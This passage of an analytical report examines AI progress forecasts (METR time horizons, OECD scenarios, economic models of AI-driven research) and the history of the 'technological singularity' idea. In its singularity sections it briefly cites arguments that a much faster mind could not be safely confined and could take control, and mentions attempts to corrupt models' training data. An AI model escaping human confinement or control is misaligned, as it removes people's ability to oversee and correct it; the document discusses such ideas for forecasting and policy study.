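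The series seems to have sped up around 2024. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip sees two trends in the chart, with a doubling time of about seven months at first and about 3.5 months after the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR noticed a possible change early on, but that first sign rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

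Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, finds a similar change in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has not obviously increased again since. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

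### Why past data can't pick the curve

Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes four months. The four rules that Hobbs and colleagues use for later doublings then give the following horizons.

| After the first doubling | Horizon after 8 months | Horizon after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 42 hours | About 180 hours |
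| The doubling time stays the same | 48 hours | About 770 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 52 hours | About 5,000 hours |

After eight months, only the path where progress stops completely would be distinguishable from the rest. The other three are within about 25% of one another, and METR's measurements aren't precise enough to separate them. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A government that waits until the paths can be told apart will have lost most of the two years.

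Ceilings are even harder to detect. At a time horizon of 12 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours would slow growth by 1.2%, lengthening a doubling time of 89 days to 90. A ceiling of 10,000 hours would slow it by 0.1%, and the doubling time would still round to 89 days. Nobody could find that difference in a few dozen scattered measurements, even though progress would stop at about six months of human work under the lower ceiling and five years under the higher one.

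METR's current tasks are also becoming too short to measure the most capable models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Even at the slowest of the three doubling times, the horizon would have passed 16 hours by May 2026, and in that month METR could say only that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached at least 16. All the projections for 2028 are therefore well outside the range that METR can currently check. Checking them would require longer tasks, and somebody would have to pay skilled people to do those tasks first to establish how long they take.

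A long horizon also doesn't guarantee that a system is useful. According to the article that reports the 12-hour figure, software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, because it was poor quality or broke their conventions. Even if the curve reaches 3,500 hours, that wouldn't by itself show that a system can replace an employee for 20 months.

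### The OECD's four scenarios

Hamish Hobbs, who had advised both CFG and the British government on their scenarios, drafted the OECD paper using evidence up to October 2025. The team reviewed research and interviewed nine technical experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, then extrapolated trends to make the scenarios more concrete. The OECD offers the scenarios as a baseline for analysing what AI might do, without assigning them probabilities.

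It describes AI using nine capability indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. The table shows four of these indicators, along with the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030.

| Scenario | Software task length | Language | Problem solving | Knowledge, learning and memory | Robotic intelligence |
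|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, for comparison | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | More than a month | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 closely resembles AI in 2025, although more people use it and it is built into more products. It still invents facts, loses track of long tasks and needs detailed instructions. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant for well-defined jobs that would take a person hours or days, but people still define the jobs and review the important decisions. Robots mostly stay in warehouses, laboratories and other controlled places.

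In the Progress Continues scenario, AI completes many computer-based professional projects that would take a person about a month, while people set the direction and limits. The systems can partly learn on the job through large working memories, stored notes and frequent retraining. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities and pursues broad goals that it can revise as circumstances change. Robots still lag behind people in most roles, except when they are built for a specific role.

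The OECD measures task lengths in 24-hour days and months of 43,830 minutes, whereas METR counts the hours a person spends working. The OECD's 24 days are therefore about 580 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week, which is much longer than the "roughly a month" in the description of the scenario. The starting point is also inconsistent. A table lists GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes, but the text gives 217, probably because somebody misread 2 hours and 17 minutes.

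The rules behind the scenarios are versions of the equation dA/dt = kAᵐ, with task length as A. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, as in Progress Slows, m is about 0.62. If each takes 10% less time, as in Progress Accelerates, m is about 1.15. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. Nobody has measured m well, and small changes in it can move the date by a decade. In their calculations, Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 with a speed-up of 30% per doubling, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with none.

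Each scenario also has variants in which abilities improve unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become more creative and better at checking their own reasoning but still can't retain what they learn after training. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", general progress stalls while AI becomes much better at coding and mathematics.

### How the scenarios have fared

Hobbs and colleagues thought it plausible that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as AI in 2025. Their Progress Stalls scenario puts the time horizon for software tasks at about 4 hours in 2030, but models had already exceeded that when the OECD published the scenarios in February 2026. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of about 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

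Part of the excess comes from METR's new tasks, because the OECD's starting figure for GPT-5 was on the old scale. Correcting for that raises the stall level to about 7 hours, which Opus 4.6 still easily exceeds.

The OECD paper reports that AI systems also improved at mathematics, from 2% to 20% between 2024 and 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

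The OECD could not fairly have been expected to know this in October 2025, when there were reasons to suspect a plateau. For example, users had not preferred GPT-5 to its predecessors in blind comparisons, even though it did better on technical tests. The paper also lists objections to its own stall scenario, including the steady record of new algorithms. But a department that still uses Progress Stalls as written is testing its plans against AI less capable than what already exists. A plateau could still begin at any time, and Hobbs and colleagues say that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Such a plateau would leave AI at the level of 2026 or later, with larger effects on jobs and security than the scenario describes.

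The other three scenarios are also out of date. All of them start from a doubling time of seven months, so even in Progress Accelerates, the horizon would have doubled only about once between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. On METR's revised scale, it rose from 214 minutes to about 720, or 1.75 doublings in six months. One model is thin evidence, but it suggests that the whole set of scenarios started with too short a horizon and too slow a growth rate. The horizon had reached 16 hours in the spring of 2026, so progress could slow considerably and still reach the Progress Continues level by mid-2030, which would require a doubling only about every ten months.

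A stall was least likely in software and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and developers can train AI on millions of attempts. The results of 2026 are weak evidence about social skill, memory or robots. The "AI as a Narrow Tool" variant, in which AI is brilliant at coding and mathematics but improves little elsewhere, therefore remains more plausible than the main stall scenario.

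Hobbs and colleagues also describe a mechanism that could slow progress and that observers can look for. The computing power (compute) that developers use to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year. This could continue only while such training used a small share of developers' total compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. On one estimate, they would reach the limit in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Epoch's index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026.

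### When AI does the research

Curves fitted to past results can't establish which path AI progress will follow, so several researchers have tried to measure what drives that progress. AI already helps to build better AI, a process often called recursive self-improvement, but it is unclear whether this help is strong enough to make progress speed up.

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

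dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^φ

L is research effort, which Jones measured in people, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by about 62% rather than 100%, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. Past discoveries may provide better tools, which raises φ, or leave only the harder problems, which lowers it.

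Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·L^λ·A^(φ − 1). If L is constant and φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. These industries have kept progress steady only by employing ever more researchers.

Now let AI supply the effort. If better technology provides proportionally more research, then L = sA for some constant s, and the equation becomes:

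dA/dt = c·s^λ·A^(λ + φ)

This is the faster-than-exponential rule from earlier, with m = λ + φ. If the sum is below 1, progress gradually slows. If it is 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth explodes and A becomes infinite after 1/((λ + φ − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. Neither exponent has to be above 1 by itself, so growth can still explode in an industry where ideas are getting harder to find, once the industry's products do the research.

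If λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5, which are invented values, and A is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, then A has a growth rate of 1.1 and becomes infinite after 1/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.6 years. It reaches a thousand times its starting value after 3.4 years, whereas steady exponential growth would take 6.3. But if λ is 0.4, then λ + φ is 0.9, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so there is no explosion even though AI is doing all the research.

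Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two and instead look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute. They warn that λ and φ needn't stay constant, so an acceleration might last a year or two and then fade.

### How compute and experiments slow the loop

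AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips and take time. A thousand brilliant AI systems sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on labour and experimental compute, so L in the equation becomes L^½·E^½, where E is compute. If AI supplies the labour but E is fixed, only half of λ contributes to the feedback. In the example above, the decisive sum falls from 1.2 to 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85. Growth is no longer explosive, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 11 years instead of 3.4. If compute grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how fast the supply of chips grows.

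Even this formula may overestimate the speedup, since it assumes that clever researchers can make up for missing compute without limit. In a stricter version, half of every project consists of experiments that nobody can shorten, so even infinitely fast researchers could only double the speed of the work. The same arithmetic applies when AI can improve one part of the training process but not another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code is already 50% efficient, the best possible AI programmer can only double its efficiency. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is fast while the easy parts are being improved and then slows when only the hard ones remain.

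Which formula is right depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought, and the evidence on this is poor. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. This shows that experiments use a lot of compute, but not that they are indispensable. A company with fewer chips and better researchers might choose its experiments more carefully. Two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate how well one input substitutes for the other, but their results were inconclusive. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) has argued that if AI labour multiplies while human labour doesn't, the tasks that still need people will reduce the value of each extra AI worker.

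Better algorithms may also need more compute before they help. In work that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. But developers may instead have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have large models, and they might look for different methods if compute became scarce.

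The feedback loop can also include compute, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce more capable AI. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. In the equal-shares example, if E grows in proportion to A, the sum returns to 1.2 and the explosion is possible again. But building data centres takes longer than improving software, and the money and electricity may run out. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that power supply will begin to restrict the growth of training runs around 2030, when the largest might need about 6 gigawatts. For comparison, all data centres in the United States used around 20 gigawatts at the time of the estimate. Data-centre projects also face local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at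 least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents protested.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help its own developers for progress to sustain itself. They begin with the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. A return of 1 means that λ + φ = 1, which is the boundary between progress fading and exploding.

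When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points. To keep the loop going, that rise must increase research effort by the same factor of 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

The actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude provided no benefit at the start of the period, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, which would require a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

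Two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Changing their inputs within reason shows why:

- The fourfold gain is what engineers reported about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.
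- Algorithms may be improving faster than they assume. One recent estimate that they cite is ten times a year rather than three. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is less than the 9% they calculate.
- The 9% is an average. If Claude gave no help during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing.

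So the conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain itself depends on numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The threshold is still useful, because an AI company could measure its own position against it.

OpenAI's spending suggests that the inputs are changing quickly. In a company chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid coding-agent time in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. This could mean agents have become far more valuable. But it also means research effort is growing faster than assumed in the calibration, and if algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower than 1.

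The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of the loop. It separates writing code from "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, and includes experimental compute as an input. In the model, AI automates coding first, and the pace then depends heavily on how fast the AI's research taste improves. Halstead's five-year estimate for the step from automated coder to expert-level AI is partly a judgement about this stage. The model has more parameters to estimate from scarce data, or guess, than the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

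Most models also treat AI development as a single project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several organisations that learn from one another, and finds that progress can be self-amplifying across the field even when it is not within any single organisation. If that is right, a company could honestly report that its own feedback was below the threshold for self-amplifying progress while the industry was above it.

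In August 2025, forecasters in a METR pilot study considered a similar question and thought a large acceleration unlikely but far from negligible. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

AI companies could gather better evidence cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, limited compute does little to slow progress, and the explosive models become more credible. If it would achieve almost nothing, adding a million AI researchers won't help much until companies build more data centres.

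## What does "technological singularity" mean, and what has the idea done to expectations?

The term "technological singularity" comes from mathematics, where some faster-than-exponential curves reach infinity at a definite date, called a singularity. Few people who use the term expect anything to become infinite. They use it for several different claims about runaway technical change, including acceleration, unpredictability and an intelligence explosion, which is a feedback loop where AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. Two people can therefore agree that the singularity is near and expect quite different things, and evidence against one version may not weaken the others.

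### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The worry that machines might out-think people is older than the computer. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) finds it in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams worked out how fast coal extraction was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes in its timeline of early arguments a 1951 passage by Alan Turing, who wrote that thinking machines would probably outstrip people before long and eventually take control.

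The word "singularity" entered the subject through a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam's 1958 recollection of it was about accelerating technology, not machines smarter than people. He recalled von Neumann saying that this acceleration seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

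The British statistician Good (1966) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay other writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

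Good's argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the term famous. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. It might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", closer links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

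Vinge's reasoning starts from evolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can imagine the results of an action and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be similarly far ahead of people. Vinge called this a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point, and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall" across the future. He thought von Neumann had been describing ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

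The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of it as a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and climbs more steeply, so the series as a whole grows exponentially. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns" and traces it back to the Big Bang. According to Fisher and Severini, he places the singularity in the mid-2040s and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

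### Pulling the claims apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the technological singularity into three schools in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
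| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. They also assume that superhuman researchers won't change the pace, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

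One claim can also be true while another is false. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, largely because firms kept hiring more researchers, so technology accelerated without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also follow a period without smooth progress. If AI research stalled for ten years until a single discovery started the explosion, a forecaster who had relied on smooth curves would get the date badly wrong. Or engineers might build one superhuman system that neither they nor the system itself could improve for decades. Its rivals couldn't foresee its plans, even though progress wasn't accelerating.

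In an older definition, used by a group of technology enthusiasts called the Extropians, a "singularity" is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. On an S-shaped path, this moment comes halfway to the ceiling, so a singularity in this sense can occur only if progress doesn't accelerate forever. Yudkowsky thinks this definition isn't very useful because nothing follows from it.

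By Fisher and Severini's count, Sandberg has distinguished at least nine overlapping versions of the concept. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), an earlier survey of the mathematics, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether AI research has increasing returns.

Unlike Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Eden (2016) looks for what the careful accounts have in common in *The Singularity Controversy*. He concludes that all combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. By discontinuity he means a turning point in history, lasting anywhere from hours to decades, beyond which people can't foresee events. The definition is useful for identifying exactly where a critic disagrees. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts acceleration and superintelligence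 but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the next step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale. However, Eden traces the modern term to von Neumann, whose remark, if Vinge read it correctly, doesn't satisfy the definition.

Eden also distinguishes between two events called the singularity. In one, software surpasses people and may threaten them. In the other, people enhance their own minds with technology and overcome disease and ageing. A government preparing for the first would look at AI companies, while one preparing for the second would look at medicine and access to it.

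Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, in which better software is enough to keep progress accelerating, from one that also needs better chip designs and from a "full-stack" explosion, which needs AI to improve chip production too. Improving software involves the shortest delays, and improving chip production involves the longest because factories take years to build. The argument that slow factory construction rules out a singularity therefore counts against a fast full-stack explosion but has little force against a software explosion.

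In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, yet that life so far was less strange than one might expect. Vinge used the event horizon to mean a limit on what people can foresee, while Altman uses it more as a point of no return, and his gentle version drops most of the discontinuity. In the same month, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible paths for American GDP per head. One line continued the historical trend, and another rose slightly above it because of AI. Two extreme lines illustrated a singularity, with income shooting upwards in one and falling to zero in the other because humanity had died out. The bank's economists saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight. Treating the singularity as an economic outcome at least makes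 it possible to look for it in economic data.

### Where the concept can mislead

Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". Treating them as a single claim can also mislead planners. Suppose a planner gives continued acceleration a probability of 80%, superintelligence 50% if acceleration continues, and a sudden break with the past 40% if both happen. The probability of all three is then 16%. A planner who dismisses the combined claim as unlikely also dismisses a 24% chance of superintelligence without a sudden break, which is roughly the outcome Chaisson expects. A planner who finds the evidence for acceleration convincing may accept the other two claims without checking them.

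The best reply is that the claims belong together to some extent. Yudkowsky himself says the core claims reinforce one another, and it would be odd to study faster research without asking what the research produces. A shared name also helped Sandberg and Eden find and compare the competing accounts.

A LessWrong page gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045. The date depends on his choice of curve, but it is easier to remember than the argument behind it. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the same history may be the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. Since a distant ceiling has almost no effect on early growth, past data can't show who is right. S-curves have misled Modis too. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around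 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion don't give a date. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, said it didn't know exactly when the explosion would occur and suspected that AI needed new insights into software more than faster hardware. But a date is useful because it allows a forecast to be proved wrong, as Good's twentieth-century forecast was. Vinge gave a range ending in 2030 because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the previous thirty.

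The claim that nobody can know what comes after the singularity is more awkward for planners, because it would make scenarios about that period pointless. Eden defends a version of it, comparing superintelligence to a black hole, whose interior observers can't see because no light escapes. The strong claim goes too far, though. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, because nobody can predict its moves without playing at its level. But a spectator who can't predict any of the moves can still predict with some confidence who will win.

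Vinge's own essay makes several predictions about what would happen after the singularity. He argues that people couldn't safely confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did, because it would have the equivalent of a year to plan every 32 seconds. He also expects ordinary, roughly human-level minds to fill many niches in a post-human world. The Singularity Institute expected danger from AI's need for scarce resources that people also need, and thought a rebellion out of resentment implausible. These arguments about what would follow could be wrong, but anyone can examine them. The claim that the future after the singularity is unpredictable therefore holds only as a warning that forecasts get worse as the minds involved become less like ours. British officials evidently thought they could still say something useful, since their Take-Off scenario describes unemployment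 and an arms race in a world where AI outperforms experts at virtually everything.

Vinge expresses the idea of inevitability most clearly, writing that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argues that even if every government feared it, each advance would bring such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini object that such claims require confidence that non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, that long historical trends persist, and that technology keeps growing exponentially. Some later writers dropped the word "singularity" but kept the logic. Fisher and Severini read Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as distancing himself from the movement but still treating technology as a single force with its own momentum.

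In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the singularity would require current trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed. Vinge himself devoted several paragraphs to the possibility that the singularity would never happen. In that case, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the complicated work of designing hardware. The result might look like a golden age, but also an end of progress. He thought the singularity couldn't be stopped if it was feasible, but that people could choose its initial conditions, much as a small push can change the direction of an avalanche. The Singularity Institute noted that if the outcome were predetermined, there would be no point in trying to influence it.

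Imagining a sudden break can lead people to overlook how slowly new technologies are adopted. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) review research on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which affect the whole economy. Economists found that large productivity gains came long after computers arrived in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because firms first needed complementary technologies. Anthis and colleagues suspect that the way people understand a technology could add to such delays.

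A believer in the singularity can answer that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could do much of the complementary work itself. An AI able to redesign a company's software and retrain its staff would shorten the delay that slowed computers. This may be right for offices, but it is less persuasive for hospitals, courts or projects that need planning permits. Vinge also expected gradual signs that the singularity was approaching, including automation that replaced higher and higher levels of work.

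### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in revised form in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information, meaning computing and what it produces, can replace other goods and inputs. If replacement is easy, cheap computing takes over more and more of the economy, and growth accelerates. If it is hard, the sectors that computing can't improve take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. A haircut, for example, takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, so it has become expensive compared with a calculation.

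Nordhaus tested several predictions of the hypothesis. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should speed up, spending should shift towards information goods as their prices fall, and owners of capital, especially information capital, should receive a growing share of national income. Capital's share had risen, as predicted, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Nordhaus concluded from the tests as a whole that the singularity was not near.

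Both versions appeared before ChatGPT, so their tests don't cover developments since then. The tests also rely on national statistics, which would show an economic singularity only once firms had put the technology to use. A software intelligence explosion inside one company might not appear in those statistics until it was well under way. Nordhaus's results are therefore evidence against the claim that computing had already put the economy on a path to explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about Good's feedback loop.

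In Fisher and Severini's account, progress depends on innovations removing bottlenecks, and a singularity requires innovations to grow faster than the bottlenecks do. They cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity has been falling across many fields, perhaps halving roughly every 13 years. Fisher and Severini treat this as a problem for anyone who expects accelerating returns. It does count against the claim that technology accelerates by itself, because people have had to put in more and more effort to keep up the pace. But it doesn't refute the intelligence explosion, in which AI would supply the extra effort.

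### Did the idea help?

Although the concept is ambiguous, it may have drawn attention to feedback long before anyone could measure it. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made a careful case for taking it seriously. He reconstructed Good's argument as a series of steps, from human-level AI to AI somewhat beyond it and then to AI far beyond it, so that a critic had to say which step failed. The argument depends largely on whether people create the first human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because parents can't keep adjusting the method to produce ever more intelligent children. A training algorithm that engineers can adjust is a better candidate.

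Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think ever faster without necessarily thinking better. Fisher and Severini would add a "competition explosion", because the rivalry Vinge described is a separate mechanism that depends on how people behave. In practice, an agreement between governments might weaken the competition without affecting the other two.

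Researchers now ask Good's question in measurable form when they estimate how much AI would have to help its own developers for progress to sustain itself. It is harder to show that the singularity literature led them to ask it. Economists reached a similar equation by studying innovation in general, and an AI company would presumably have asked the question anyway after seeing its own engineers work faster every month. Good's essay also linked the explosion to the problem of control, and Muehlhauser finds both ideas in a text Good wrote in 1959. Their early appearance is the best evidence that the idea was useful. Universities mostly did not study the subject, and Fisher and Severini hold them partly responsible for the loose arguments that developed outside academia.

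### Expectations that change the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A prophecy can also be self-defeating. If a health ministry predicts an epidemic and everyone stays at home, the epidemic may not happen.

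Fisher and Severini think the belief in inevitable AGI is partly self-fulfilling. A company that expects somebody to build AGI whatever happens sees little to gain by holding back and a lot to gain by being first, so it spends more and moves faster. Its rivals see this, conclude that AGI is coming and do the same. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Unlike a run on a sound bank, which depositors' beliefs alone can cause, this outcome also requires AGI to be technically possible.

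In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) defines a social singularity as a break in the way society behaves, which people cause because they expect the technological singularity. It begins when their reactions become strong enough to change how companies develop AI, how others use it or how governments control it. The social upheaval can therefore come before the technology, rather than after it as usually expected, and the technology may never arrive. Alarm at the idea of a singularity might even lead people to prevent one.

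Jedlička criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over economic, cultural and political decisions and people lose influence. He objects that these scenarios contain plenty of feedback, but all of it makes things worse, and nobody organises effective resistance. He points out that English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and that farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won rules on AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are also skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers.

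Jedlička expects countries to react differently. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb job losses more peacefully, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. If a company dismisses staff after a bad business decision and the public blames AI, he thinks the blame matters more for politics than the true cause. A planner might therefore track who or what people blame for job losses, as well as how many jobs are lost.

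The concept has weaknesses. Jedlička doesn't say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, and he accepts that the reaction could speed AI up, slow it down, stop it or fail altogether, so no outcome would clearly count against him. The Luddites are also a doubtful precedent for his main claim because, as he notes, their direct effect was often short-lived. He offers the historical cases as ways of thinking about the future rather than as predictions. His objection to scenarios in which society never pushes back doesn't depend on the new term, and it applies equally to the British scenario sets, which deliberately exclude policy responses.

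### How much of this influence has anyone measured?

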